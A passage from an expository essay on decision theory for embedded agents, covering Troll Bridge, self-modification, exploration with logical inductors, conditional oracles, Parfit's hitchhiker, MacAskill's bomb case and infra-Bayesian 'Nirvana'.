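The problem is that the precaution creates the fact that justifies it. Because a sound version of this agent accepts the argument, it never crosses, just as the agent on the left path never goes right because it expects to be damaged if it does. Supposing that the agent crosses also makes the consistency of arithmetic seem to depend on whether it does. An agent with a different program that walked across would get 10. A designer who seriously doubted Peano arithmetic might still prefer to stay, but she would want to know how likely an inconsistency was, whereas the proof-based agent refuses without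 using any such probability.

The proof relies on Löb's theorem, so it doesn't automatically apply to an agent with limited reasoning that only assigns probabilities to mathematical claims. But it would be strange if being worse at logic were enough for an agent to escape the troll.

### Trusting one's own rule

An agent that doubts its own reasoning may want to do more than avoid bridges. If it can edit its program, it may prefer to set its later choices in advance rather than leave them to its decision rule. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) asks when an updateless agent has no reason to do this. Earlier work studied agents that had to prove their actions met some standard, and Löb's theorem made it hard for them to trust later versions of themselves. *Understanding Trust* instead studies agents that maximize expected utility, which don't face that obstacle.

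The result is easy to show for UDT1.1, which chooses a whole policy at once. Demski and colleagues assume that the world is fair, meaning that a policy's value depends only on the outward behavior it produces. A robot might rewire itself with a soldering iron to guarantee some later action. It could instead pretend to rewire itself and then take the same action. Both policies look the same from outside, so they have the same value, and the agent never strictly prefers to rewire itself.

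Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because a single calculation fixes all the agent's choices, so no part of the agent has to trust another. A realistic agent can't work out all its future choices in advance. They therefore turn to Dai's first version, which they call UDT 1.0. It chooses one response at a time, and in their formulation it evaluates each response by conditioning on it.

An agent using UDT 1.0 can have good reason to distrust itself. Suppose it must press a red or a green button on each of two tries. Its memory of the first press is erased before the second, but it always knows which try it is on. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks it presses red on the other try with probability r, then red is worth 5r and green is worth 10 × (1 − r), so red looks better whenever r is above two thirds. An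 agent with that belief would gain from an edit that forced both presses to be green.

For UDT 1.0, Demski and colleagues prove that the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself under five conditions:

- Each modification changes the agent's response to exactly one other observation, and the new response isn't itself a modification.
- A modification is worth the same as pretending to make it and already having the response it would install.
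- The agent expects that letting its own maximization pick the other response will do at least as well as the best pair of responses it can find.
- The agent is certain that the response its rule picks for one observation is also part of the best pair, so that problems like the one with the buttons don't arise.
- The agent gives a probability of 1 to following its decision rule.

The proof compares making a modification with leaving the second response to the agent's rule. By the second condition, the modification is worth no more than the best pair of responses. By the third and fourth, the agent expects to do at least as well by letting its rule choose the second response. By the fifth, the agent is already certain that its rule will choose that response, so it can leave the choice to the rule by taking an ordinary action and modifying nothing.

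The fifth condition leaves no probability that the agent will break its rule. But the agent can know that the rule will pick its action without knowing which action that will be, because it hasn't finished the calculation. It can therefore give several actions a nonzero probability and condition on each of them without supposing that it has broken its rule. When it conditions on taking the $5, it supposes that the rule prescribes taking the $5, not that a cosmic ray made it break the rule.

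The comparison can change a great deal if the agent's probability of following its rule is slightly below 1. Suppose the agent gives a probability of one in a million to breaking its rule at a later choice, and considers a present action that it is 50% likely to take. Supposing that it takes this action can raise the probability of the later failure to at most two in a million. The agent might then reasonably pay a little for a device that prevents the failure. But if the present action is itself only one in a million likely, supposing it can raise the probability of a later failure to 1. The agent may conclude that if it took this action, it would be malfunctioning and should lock in its later choices immediately. This cannot happen if the agent's probability of following its rule is exactly 1, because supposing any action with a nonzero probability leaves it at 1.

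Demski and colleagues call their results mathematical sketches and describe the limits on self-modification as severe. They also think the third condition is too strong, because it requires the agent to know how good its later choice will be without knowing what it will choose. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you find it. The proof also needs an agent that can form expectations about its own expectations, which no computable system can do perfectly.

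Demski and colleagues would like the agent to use the method of Garrabrant and colleagues for its logical uncertainty about which action the rule will pick, but the early beliefs of an agent using that method can be almost anything. An updateless agent keeps using its initial probabilities, so if it evaluates its options from those early beliefs, its judgments will be close to arbitrary. Demski and colleagues suggest further conditions that might make the beliefs good enough, and conjecture that a better theorem would follow, but they haven't proved one.

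## Making every action possible on purpose

If only agents damaged by a cosmic ray ever take the right path, a designer can change the evidence about that path by making undamaged agents take it occasionally, a technique called exploration. With some small probability e, the agent takes an action regardless of what its calculations favor. Otherwise, it takes the action with the highest expected utility.

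If sound agents go right 1% of the time and damage sends one agent in a million right, almost every agent that goes right is sound. The agent's estimate of the value of going right then comes mostly from sound agents like itself. With the payoffs used earlier, that value is 10 − 100 × 0.000001/0.010001, or about 9.99, so the agent starts going right.

### Exploring and merely being unsure

In a comment on Demski and Garrabrant's *Decision Theory* (2018), Gurkenglas suggested that a tiny amount of uncertainty could solve the problem of the $5 and $10 bills. The agent would choose a probability of taking each bill, and neither probability could be exactly zero. Suppose it had a spurious proof that the $5 bill pays 5 and the $10 bill pays 0. It would take the $5 as often as it could, with probability 1 − e, and the $10 with the remaining probability e. It would expect a payoff of 5 − 5e but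 actually get 5 + 5e on average, because the $10 bill pays 10. The spurious claim would be false, so the argument from Löb's theorem could no longer prove it.

Garrabrant replied that this was "a grain of exploration" and more than uncertainty, because the agent does take the $10 some of the time. If its program always took the $5 and it merely believed it had a small chance of taking the $10, that belief would be unjustified, and the agent would never receive a payment that contradicted its low estimate of what taking the $10 would yield.

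Gurkenglas's proposal also assumes that each action has one payoff, however often the agent takes it. In Garrabrant's counterexample, the agent and a predictor each show one side of a coin, and the agent wins if the sides match. The predictor knows the agent's probability of showing heads but not which side the agent will show. The predictor shows heads if that probability is below one half, and tails otherwise. An agent that nearly always shows tails therefore wins whenever it explores by showing heads. If it then switches to heads, the predictor switches to tails and the agent starts losing. The agent does best by showing each side half the time, but it can't learn this if it treats the value of each side as fixed.

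### Logical inductors and the probabilistic chicken rule

To explore only when necessary, an agent needs a probability for its own next action. It can get one from a logical inductor, a kind of method that Garrabrant and colleagues introduced for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical claims. The probabilities work like market prices that change from day to day. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents means a probability of 30%. Roughly, a method qualifies as a logical inductor if no trader using an efficient program can make unlimited profits from its prices while risking a limited amount. If the inductor kept selling shares in true sentences of some easily recognized kind for 50 cents, a trader could buy them forever, so those prices have to rise.

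This standard doesn't ensure sensible prices for actions the agent never takes. Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, considers an agent that chooses between the two bills every day by comparing their conditional expectations. Suppose one trader starts with most of the money in the market. It bets that the $10 will be worth nothing if the agent takes it, and the bet is void if the agent doesn't. The agent relies on the market's prices, so it takes the $5. The trader loses nothing and makes the same bet the next day. Its bets on the $5 are accurate, so it loses nothing on those either, and the agent can go on taking the $5 forever.

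A reader asked whether it would help to give other traders enough money to keep the probability of each action above some minimum. Sam Eisenstat answered that the troublesome trader loses money only if the agent actually takes the $10, not if the market merely expects it to.

The remedy is a probabilistic version of the chicken rule, which told a proof-based agent to take any action that it proves it won't take:

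```
agent(), on each day:
    if the probability that I take the $5 is below e, take the $5
    else if the probability that I take the $10 is below e, take the $10
    else take the bill with the higher conditional expectation
```

The rule repairs the choice between the bills as follows:

1. Suppose that the agent takes the $5 day after day.
2. The inductor notices the pattern, and its probability that the agent will take the $10 falls.
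3. When that probability drops below e, the agent takes the $10.
4. The agent receives $10, and the trader that bet against the $10 has to pay.
5. This happens again and again until the trader can no longer hold the price down.
6. The conditional expectation of the $10 becomes accurate. In the long run, the agent takes the $10 on all but a fraction e of days at most.

The rule also keeps the agent from predicting when it will explore. If the inductor became confident that today was an ordinary day, the probability of the unusual action would fall below e, and the agent would take that action. Garrabrant's talk *What Would I Do?* uses the same trick to make a deterministic program imitate a coin. The program goes left if it assigns a probability below one half to going left, and goes right otherwise. If the inductor learned a pattern in the program's choices, the program would break it.

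*Embedded Agency* points out that an agent could put exploration days in a separate category if it knew when it was about to explore. It could believe that the $10 bill pays $10 on exploration days and nothing on ordinary days, and it would test the first belief repeatedly but never the second.

Eisenstat notes that a logical inductor which obeys basic logic and is certain of whatever it has already proved can handle the two bills without exploring. The example represents harder problems, where the agent can't prove what an action yields and has to generalize from experience. In the discussion after his talk, Garrabrant agreed that the exploration rule is "pretty awful", but thought it was the best available protection against spurious counterfactuals.

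### Actions that the agent can try only once

The most obvious problem is that some experiments are irreversible. *Musings on Exploration* lists launching a nuclear arsenal, flying downward when near the ground, and overwriting one's own source code with random bits. An agent that tries such an action on 1% of its decisions has about a 0.004% chance of making 1,000 decisions without taking it. Researchers usually study logical-inductor agents in problems that score each day separately, so these problems can't represent an action that ruins all the days after it.

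Reducing e lowers this risk but makes the estimates less accurate, because dividing by a smaller probability magnifies any error in the numerator. An error of 0.001 in the numerator becomes an error of 0.1 for an action with a probability of 1%, and 10 for an action with a probability of 0.01%.

Garrabrant suggests that an agent could let simulated versions of itself do most of the exploring. It would simulate worlds where its random numbers had come out differently and learn from what happened there. This works only if nobody else learns from those worlds. Another agent who could see them might punish the agent in the real world for something it did only in a simulation.

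Another option is for the agent to explore only when it expects to gain more from the information than it loses by experimenting, and doesn't expect irreversible harm. This agent would leave the arsenal alone. But its choices depend on its initial beliefs, and if it starts out convinced that any departure from its routine leads to hell, it will never depart from it. *Musings on Exploration* proposes that such an agent should ask a human whenever it suspects a trap, and predicts that safer evidence can rule out most imaginary traps. For example, a small nuclear test in an uninhabited area provides evidence about a large arsenal.

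The same post predicts that a capable agent would edit exploration out of its own program. A reader objects that it would keep exploring if it recognized that it couldn't otherwise evaluate its options. (The post doesn't count a version of Troll Bridge that punishes exploration itself as a fair objection, because similar traps would defeat most methods of learning by experiment.)

### Habits and exceptions

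Exploration shows the agent what happens when it takes an action unexpectedly. If people respond to the agent's habits, the same action may have a different result once it becomes a habit. *Embedded Agency* describes an exploring agent that applies for a job as a security guard. The interviewer wants a guard who won't steal and can read the agent's source code, but may be unable to foresee a rare exploratory theft or willing to overlook it.

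Suppose the job is worth 10 to the agent and the goods it could steal are worth 5. While the agent is normally honest, it gets the job, and when it occasionally steals to explore, it gets 15 in total. It concludes that stealing is better and makes it a habit. The interviewer sees this habit in the agent's code and doesn't hire the agent, which then gets nothing. An occasional exploratory act of honesty doesn't get the agent hired either, so it can no longer learn by exploring what an honest habit would earn.

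Garrabrant constructs a similar case with the two bills. The agent keeps the bill it takes and also receives $100 multiplied by the probability the logical inductor assigned to the agent taking the $5. The inductor acts as the predictor and can't predict when the agent will explore, so on any given day the bonus is the same whichever bill the agent takes.

| The agent's habit | Total if it takes the $5 | Total if it takes the $10 |
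|---|---|---|
| Almost always takes the $5 | about $105 | about $110 |
| Almost always takes the $10 | about $5 | about $10 |

Each row is accurate, and in each row the $10 is better by $5. The agent therefore learns to take the $10 and ends up with about $10 a day, although a habit of taking the $5 would have earned it about $105. It would have to compare the rows to see that the other habit is better. This is the first of Garrabrant's two obstacles, that untaken actions are not observable.

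The same thing happens in the prisoner's dilemma if the opponent is about as powerful as the agent and tries to imitate it. An agent that starts out cooperating finds that it does better when it randomly defects, because the opponent couldn't foresee those defections. It defects more often, the opponent comes to expect this, and both end up defecting.

Agents that learn the value of each action by trial and error have a related limitation. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) reports a result by Bell and colleagues for environments whose rewards depend on the agent's policy. In these environments, the agents can't settle on a policy that stops looking best once they adopt it, and they may miss the best policy. They couldn't settle on a habit of taking the $5, for example, because an agent with that habit would gain another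 $5 by taking the $10.

The probabilistic chicken rule can even cause the bad choice directly. *CDT=EDT=UDT* applies the rule to Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. If the predictor is perfect, an agent that sees a full box and trusts what it sees can infer that it will one-box. This makes it too sure of its action, so the rule makes it two-box. The predictor foresees this and leaves the large box empty.

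One response is to explore in a way that other parties can foresee. But if the agent itself can foresee when it will explore, the conditional expectations of the other actions become unreliable again. *Predictable Exploration* suggests using the beliefs of a logical inductor that has run for only a short time. A predictor that has thought for longer can then work out when the agent will explore, but the inductor itself can't. To avoid making the agent less intelligent, the early inductor chooses only a policy for responding to the conclusions of a later one. It is hard to decide how early to make this choice, since an inductor's first beliefs may be wild.

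### A secret the agent already knows

Garrabrant's second obstacle remains even if the predictor can foresee every exploratory act. Suppose the agent knows a secret number that is either 0 or 1, and the predictor thinks each is equally likely. The agent chooses one of the two bills as before. If the number is 1, the agent also receives $100 times the probability the predictor assigns to the agent taking the $5 if the number is 0.

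When the number is 1, the agent takes the $10 because taking the $5 wouldn't change what it does when the number is 0. When the number is 0, it also takes the $10, because there is no bonus. Ignoring exploration, it gets $10 either way. An agent that took the $5 on 0 and the $10 on 1 would get $5 half the time and $110 the other half, for an average of $57.50.

This is close to counterfactual mugging and to Alice's game with the hidden card. Garrabrant compares it to a person who maintains plausible deniability even when she has no secret, so that her behavior reveals nothing when she does have one. An agent that hadn't yet learned the number would want to commit itself, because even committing to take the $5 every time would earn it $55 on average.

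Under updateless decision theory, the agent chooses its policy using the probabilities it assigned to the secret number before learning it. Exploration doesn't help, because the results of each act still come after the agent has learned the number. A logical inductor doesn't provide a suitable earlier viewpoint either. Its beliefs change as it thinks, and Garrabrant knows of no way to return to its earlier beliefs as a Bayesian returns to her prior.

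### Exploring less and less

An agent with a fixed exploration rate also never stops making deliberate mistakes. *Density Zero Exploration*, which credits the idea to Garrabrant, asks how quickly the rate can fall without letting a rich trader mislead the agent forever.

A rate of 1/2ⁿ on day n falls too quickly. The probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to 1, so the agent explores only about once, on average, in its whole existence. A trader with enough money can survive so little exploration and keep a good action looking bad. A rate of 1/n also falls to zero, but its sum grows without limit. The agent then explores about 14 times, on average, in the first million days, compared with 10,000 times at a fixed rate of 1%.

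Even 1/n can fail if some days matter more than others. The trader might interfere only on days 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, where the exploration probabilities are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, which again add up to 1. This can be fixed by giving a separate exploration schedule to every set of days that a program can pick out efficiently. Each set gets a positive weight p, and the weights add up to 1. On the k-th day in a set, that set adds p/k to the agent's probability of exploring. Every such infinite set then gets unlimited exploration, while the overall rate still falls to zero.

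The agent's choices therefore approach the best ones if each action affects only the day the agent takes it. Irreversible actions remain a problem because the agent has to keep trying every action, however rarely.

### Conditional oracles

An agent can avoid exploring if it conditions on what nearly identical agents would do when they explore. The AI researcher Jessica Taylor develops this idea in *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles*. Suppose an evidential agent is certain that it will take the $5 and has a meaningless low estimate for the $10. Its beliefs and actions are consistent, but if it gave the $10 any probability at all, its estimate would be correct and it would take the $10. Taylor's design rules out such fragile combinations of beliefs and actions.

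The agent consults a conditional oracle, an imaginary device that compares conditional probabilities. For example, the agent can use it to find out whether winning is more likely given that the agent takes the $10 or given that it takes the $5. The oracle's answers influence the agent, so they must be correct about a world they help produce. If the agent never takes the $10, any answer about taking the $10 would count as correct.

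Taylor therefore requires the oracle's behavior to be the limit of a sequence of slightly wrong oracles, each of which has some chance of giving every possible combination of answers. With any of these oracles, the agent sometimes takes each bill, so the conditional payoffs are correct and favor the $10. The limit must therefore favor the $10 too. Taylor proves that an oracle meeting this requirement exists, and that an agent using one always takes the $10. She compares this to Selten's trembling hand, since the errors occur only in the sequence and not in the final agent.

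Gurkenglas wanted something similar, an exploration probability so small that the agent never explores. Garrabrant replied that this is like giving the agent an endless private string of random digits and telling it to explore only if every digit is zero. If the designer also promises that these digits affect nothing else, conditioning on exploration has the same effect as changing the action directly. The agent gets sensible values because the designer has supplied a causal counterfactual.

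Without such a promise, the limit can depend on how the errors are distributed. Taylor later gave an example in a comment on *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles*. Her basic agent handles two actions at a time, so a choice among three actions takes two stages. The first stage either stops, for a payoff of 0, or passes control to the second stage, which chooses between payoffs of 1/2 and 1. The agent should pass control and then choose 1.

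Suppose the first stage normally passes control and the second normally chooses 1/2, with a small probability e that the second stage chooses 1 by mistake. (The second stage has a choice prepared even if the first one stops.) Consider two patterns of error:

- **Independent errors.** The first stage stops by mistake with probability e, whatever the second stage would choose.
- **Linked errors.** The first stage stops in 90% of the cases where the second would choose 1, and never stops otherwise.

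| What the second stage would choose | Expected payoff with independent errors | Expected payoff with linked errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 − e | 0.1 |
| 1/2 | (1 − e)/2 | 0.5 |

As e shrinks to zero, the value of choosing 1 approaches 1 if the errors are independent but stays at 0.1 if they are linked. An agent that learns from independent errors therefore switches to 1, while one that learns from linked errors keeps choosing 1/2. The agent's choice depends on whether the errors were linked, even though neither stage makes errors in the limit.

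Taylor's requirement allows linked errors, because both stages consult the same randomized oracle. She calls these errors "irrational threats", because the first stage in effect threatens to throw everything away if the second chooses well. An oracle that could compare three actions at once would fix this example, but she still considers the problem serious for sequences of decisions and for several agents who share a goal. The problem doesn't arise with the two bills, because taking the $10 yields 10 whatever mistake led the agent to take it.

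### Scoring an agent on its counterfactuals

Exploration produces useful estimates only if the agent doesn't learn too much before using them. In *An environment for studying counterfactuals*, the forum writer Nisan builds a test around this difficulty. Instead of choosing an action directly, the agent states how likely each payoff would be if it took each action. The environment usually carries out the action with the highest expected payoff according to these statements, but occasionally carries out an exploratory action instead.

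The agent starts with accurate probabilities for everything in the problem, including its own behavior. It then receives an observation, which may contain useful facts about the world but also lets it infer whether it is about to explore. Nisan judges the agent by its utility and by the accuracy of its statement about the action the environment carried out.

For instance, suppose one of two envelopes holds $10 and the other $5, with the $10 equally likely to be in either. The agent observes which envelope holds the $10 and whether this is an exploration round. An agent that ignores this observation can condition on taking each envelope, because exploration gives both actions a nonzero probability. But it values both at $7.50, and earns that much on average.

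An agent that uses the whole observation learns that the $10 is on the left and that this is an ordinary round. If its rule picks the left envelope, taking the right one has probability zero, so its value is 0/0. If its rule picks the right envelope, the value of taking the left one is 0/0, and the agent may be stuck with the $5. The agent still explores in other rounds, but that no longer helps because it knows this round isn't one of them.

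The test has to count utility as well as accuracy, because accuracy alone wouldn't expose the second agent. It could state on ordinary rounds that the $5 envelope pays $5 and the other pays nothing, and give correct payoffs for both on exploration rounds. Every statement the environment checked would be accurate, yet the agent would keep taking the $5.

One reader called exploration "a hack" and thought that a good decision theory should need only an agent's natural uncertainty about where its thinking will lead. Another replied that gamblers learning which slot machine pays best also have to try machines that look worse. The first reader answered that those gamblers explore to gather information for later rounds, a reason that doesn't apply to a decision made only once. But the observation in Nisan's test represents further thought by a logical inductor, and that thought can remove natural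 uncertainty just as it removes uncertainty about exploring.

A better agent would use the observation to learn that the $10 is in the left envelope, then set aside what it had learned about whether this is an exploration round. It could still condition on taking the right envelope, and would value that action at $5. These two pieces of information are easy to separate in the envelope example, but a logical inductor may learn an action's value and whether it will take that action from the same piece of reasoning.

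Even with a perfect separation, the agent wouldn't pay in counterfactual mugging, because it would set aside what it knew about its own choice but would still know that the coin had landed heads.

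## Situations that the agent's own rule makes impossible or very unlikely

A rule can exclude observations as well as actions. In counterfactual mugging, a coin flip determines what the agent sees. If a predictor chooses what the agent sees instead, the agent's response to a situation can determine whether it ever faces it.

The philosopher Derek Parfit described such a case, now called Parfit's hitchhiker. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, an agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers to take the agent to the city if it will withdraw $1,000 there and pay her. She can't enforce the deal, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy. Dying is as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000.

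Once the agent is in the city, paying gains it nothing, so causal and evidential agents refuse. If they can foresee this, they can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver usually leaves them behind. The two policies are worth:

Pay in the city = 0.99 × (−$1,000) + 0.01 × (−$1,000,000) = −$10,990

Refuse in the city = 0.99 × (−$1,000,000) + 0.01 × $0 = −$990,000

An updateless agent therefore pays.

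### A city that the agent never reaches

Now suppose the driver never makes a mistake. An agent that wouldn't pay never reaches the city, but the driver still has to work out what that agent would do there. Chris Leong, in *Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors*, points out that putting this agent in the city contradicts the description of the problem, and any statement follows from a contradiction. Conditional probability doesn't help either, because the agent's probability of refusing given that it is in the city is 0/0.

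Leong first considers giving the driver a small error rate. The driver draws a number from 1 to 10,000, picks up anyone if it is 1, and otherwise judges perfectly. Even if the driver draws 120, we can easily imagine a draw of 1 that puts the refuser in the city. The policy of refusing is then worth −$999,900 instead of −$1,000,000, and paying is still worth −$1,000. Because the error is the driver's, an agent that refuses in the city has no reason to think it is damaged, unlike the agent that goes right only because of a cosmic ray.

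But replacing a perfect predictor with a nearly perfect one changes the problem the agent faces. Leong notes that an agent may reasonably treat the two differently. Suppose the agent would pay a driver who predicts perfectly but not one who is fallible. If a perfect predictor imagined a fallible driver to predict the agent's behavior, she would leave it to die, although it would have paid her.

Leong's solution is to ask about inputs instead of situations, much like the observation counterfactuals in the Happy Dance problem. The driver can base her decision on what the agent's program returns for the input "you are in the city", even if the agent could never get there. Leong later realized that updateless decision theory already does something very similar, since its policies also specify outputs for such inputs.

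The output may still be bad. An agent has contradictory beliefs if it reads "you are in the city", trusts that the driver predicts perfectly and knows that it refuses to pay. If it chooses by searching for proofs, it can then derive spurious counterfactuals about paying. Leong credits Slepnev with pointing out this problem years earlier. In Leong's design, a separate step turns the agent's observations into a label for a type of situation, and the decision procedure maps that label to an action without assuming that the situation is consistent. An agent that receives an "impossible" input can also conclude that its model of the driver is wrong.

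### The bomb in the free box

The hitchhiker wants to reach the city, but in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher William MacAskill describes a case where the agent would rather avoid the unlikely observation. The agent must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. Left is free, but a predictor put a bomb in it if she predicted that the agent would take Right, and nothing in it if she predicted Left.

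The predictor, who died long ago, made her forecast by simulating the agent. She errs once in a trillion trillion cases. The agent sees a bomb in Left and a note explaining that she predicted Right. Taking Left means burning to death. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never face another prediction, so its choice can't affect its reputation.

Functional decision theory recommends taking Left. To see why, suppose that the simulation also saw a bomb, and let V be the value of the agent's life in dollars. The agent takes Left if it sees that Left is empty, whatever its policy is for seeing a bomb.

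| Policy on seeing a bomb | If the predictor is right | If the predictor is wrong | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take Left | No bomb, costs nothing | Bomb, costs V | 10⁻²⁴ × V |
| Take Right | Bomb, costs $100 | No bomb, costs nothing | (1 − 10⁻²⁴) × $100 |

Paying the $100 is the better policy only if 10⁻²⁴ × V is greater than (1 − 10⁻²⁴) × $100, so V must be above about 10²⁶ dollars, roughly a trillion times the yearly output of the world economy. If the agent values its life at $1,000,000, as in the hitchhiker problem, the policy of taking Left costs it 10⁻¹⁸ dollars on average.

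The threshold is so high because the predictor is almost never wrong. With an error rate of one in a million, it would be about $100 million. With an error rate of one in a hundred, it would be $9,900, and a functional agent with an ordinary attachment to life would take Right.

The result also depends on what the simulation saw, which MacAskill doesn't specify. A commenter on his post points out that if it saw an empty Left box, the predictor learned only how the agent responds to an empty box. The agent can then take Left when it is empty and Right when it holds a bomb, at an average cost of 10⁻²² dollars, so even an updateless agent would pay the $100 on seeing the bomb. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* (2026) removes the ambiguity by specifying that the predictor forecast what the agent would do on seeing a bomb.

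### The objection that the agent knowingly burns

MacAskill appeals to a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs: an agent that is certain of the state of the world and the result of each action should take the action with the highest payoff. The agent can see that Left will kill it and that Right costs $100, so by this principle it should take Right. He considers the advice to take Left much less plausible than even the worst advice of the causal and evidential theories. Some may object that nobody should be completely certain of anything they observe, but he replies that a similar principle for near-certainty would work as well.

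Schwarz makes the same objection in *On Functional Decision Theory*, using the example of a blackmailer who demands a single payment of $1 to keep a ruinous secret. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, and the victim will never be in a similar position again. Functional decision theory recommends refusing because people who refuse rarely get blackmailed. Schwarz thinks this is irrelevant to someone who has already received the demand, because not being blackmailed is no longer an option for them.

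A reader named James replied that the theory does recommend paying if the demand is small enough relative to the blackmailer's error rate. Suppose ruin costs $100,000, and the blackmailer targets everyone who would pay and a fraction u of those who wouldn't. A policy of paying costs $1, and a policy of refusing costs u × $100,000 on average, so paying is better if u is above one in 100,000. Schwarz accepted that the theory may recommend paying in some cases, but his objection still applies if the blackmailer is more reliable. If u is one in a million, the theory recommends refusing, and a refuser who gets blackmailed anyway loses $100,000 to save $1.

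In another of Schwarz's cases, a person is deciding whether to have a child, which would make her life miserable. She has reason to believe that her father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If following the theory meant not having children, she might never have existed, and she prefers a miserable life to none. Schwarz concludes that under the theory she should have the child, although nothing she does now can change the fact that she was born. James objected that the father's choice can't have been the same, because his own existence didn't depend on it in that way. Schwarz answered that the daughter needs only a reason to believe it was the same, and asked for a proper application of the theory to the case.

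### The reply that the policy is better

Defenders of taking Left count all the cases, including those without a bomb. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* points out that an agent with this policy survives without paying in all but one of 10²⁴ cases. It quotes the forum user Vaniver, who compares MacAskill's argument to pointing at people whose plane crashed. Demski, replying under MacAskill's post, compares the agent to a gambler who accepted a bet at excellent odds and complains after losing.

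These comparisons leave out what troubles the critics. By the time the passenger and the gambler learn of their bad luck, they can do nothing about it, but the agent can still take Right. A defender has to explain why the agent should follow the earlier calculation anyway.

Demski argues that a decision problem includes the probabilities that define it. MacAskill states an error rate, so his problem also contains cases in which Left is empty, and Demski judges a policy by its expected utility over all the cases. He also thinks that anyone who poses a problem should specify a process that predictably puts agents into it, so that one can measure how well different agents do under that process.

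MacAskill objects that judging choices by earlier probabilities would make people ignore what they learn. Suppose you expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but have since tasted both and prefer hummus. Avocado seems to be the better choice by the earlier probabilities. Demski replies that the best policy by those probabilities is to choose whichever you turn out to prefer, which is hummus. Updating gives the same answer here, but not in the bomb case, where the agent's response to a bomb also affects whether it finds one.

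Critics and defenders can therefore agree on all the numbers and still disagree about which probabilities should guide the choice. A critic conditions on the bomb being there, so Left loses V and Right loses $100 whether the predictor errs once in a hundred cases or once in 10²⁴. A defender keeps the original probabilities, so the error rate matters a great deal. Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its judgment from neutral premises.

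The critics' examples also require a fallible predictor. One reader told Schwarz that nearly all the situations in which functional agents do worse are logically impossible, because a perfect blackmailer would never have approached such agents. Schwarz replied that he had fallible predictors in mind. The small error rate that let Leong imagine a refuser in the city also makes it possible for an agent to burn.

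### Acts, dispositions and selfishness

MacAskill proposes evaluating acts and dispositions separately. A causal theorist could then say that taking Right is the correct act, but that it would have been better to be the kind of agent that takes Left. Schwarz makes a related distinction in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*. A rational agent might turn itself in advance into an automaton that one-boxes, and would then carry out its plan without deciding anything. On this view, a designer could have good reason to install a policy that no agent could rationally choose when looking at the bomb.

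Demski rejects the separation. He thinks the best decision procedure should follow the best policy, and the best policy should take the best actions. He adds that causal and evidential agents would often choose a different procedure for their future decisions if they could, while a functional agent would keep its own.

Whether a disposition is better also depends on which problems the agent is likely to face. Schwarz imagines a demon who fills the opaque box only for agents who would *two-box* in Newcomb's problem. Everyone takes both boxes from this demon, but one-boxers leave with $1,000 and two-boxers with $1,001,000. Suppose an agent meets Newcomb's predictor with probability p and the demon otherwise, and that neither makes mistakes. Then:

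Being a one-boxer = p × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000

Being a two-boxer = p × $1,000 + (1 − p) × $1,001,000

Being a one-boxer is better only if p is above about 0.50025. A commenter argued that everyday life often resembles Newcomb's problem, because people give opportunities to those they judge trustworthy. The commenter added that such demons are rare. Schwarz replied that real people also care about integrity and one another, so a causal agent with ordinary human values might cooperate anyway.

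Selfishness makes the bomb case harder for updateless agents. If the simulation also sees a bomb, the agent can't tell whether it is the simulation or the real person. The commenter who asked what the simulation saw imagines someone who cares only about herself, whichever of the two she is. If she is the simulation, she stops existing as soon as she chooses, so the choice makes no difference to her. Left kills her if she is the real person, so she takes Right.

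Updateless decision theory can't represent this preference, because its utilities apply to whole histories of the world, which don't mark any one person as "me". The commenter considers this a problem for applying the theory to humans, who plausibly have such values, but not for designing an AI, which needn't have them. Another reader replied that even this selfish person would want to commit to Left before opening her eyes.

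### Whether the forecast depends on the choice

The policy calculation also requires the forecast to change with the agent's output. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) assumes this dependence when it defends the theory's recommendations. MacAskill doubts that there is always a fact about whether the dependence holds. He imagines a foreign calculator that prints a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one doesn't. The two calculators run the same algorithm if the sign means "positive" in that country, and different algorithms if it doesn't. Whether a predictor runs the agent's algorithm could likewise depend on how someone interprets the simulation.

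A predictor might not run anything like the agent's algorithm. MacAskill supposes that Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box, so the predictor needs to know only the agent's nationality. Functional decision theory then seems to recommend two-boxing, although the intuition in favor of one-boxing never depended on how the predictor made the forecast. Demski is unsure that one-boxing is right against such crude methods. He suggests that if an agent's choice has something to do with a fairy tale that 10% of Scots read as children, imagining that the agent chose differently might change what those 10% do, but probably not enough to change the forecast. He accepts that defining this dependence is a serious problem, but thinks other decision theories face it too.

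### Ruling out wrong forecasts by making them too good

Alexander Appel and Vanessa Kosoy developed a way to handle predictors without assigning probabilities to their forecasts. In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, they describe an agent that considers a set of possible environments and picks the policy with the best worst case. They imagine an adversary called Murphy, who sees the agent's policy and then chooses the environment where that policy does worst.

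To represent a predictor, they include a separate environment for each forecast she might make. If the agent ever acts contrary to the forecast, it enters "Nirvana", an imaginary state with the best possible reward. Murphy wants the agent to do badly, so he avoids any environment where this could happen. In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, the payoffs are:

| Agent's policy | Forecast is one-boxing | Forecast is two-boxing | Worst case |
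|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | $1,000,000 | Nirvana | $1,000,000 |
| Two-box | Nirvana | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The agent one-boxes without using a causal graph or dividing by the probability of its own action. Appel later wrote that the device had looked like a "weird hack that happens to work" but that it follows naturally from a more elegant version of the mathematics.

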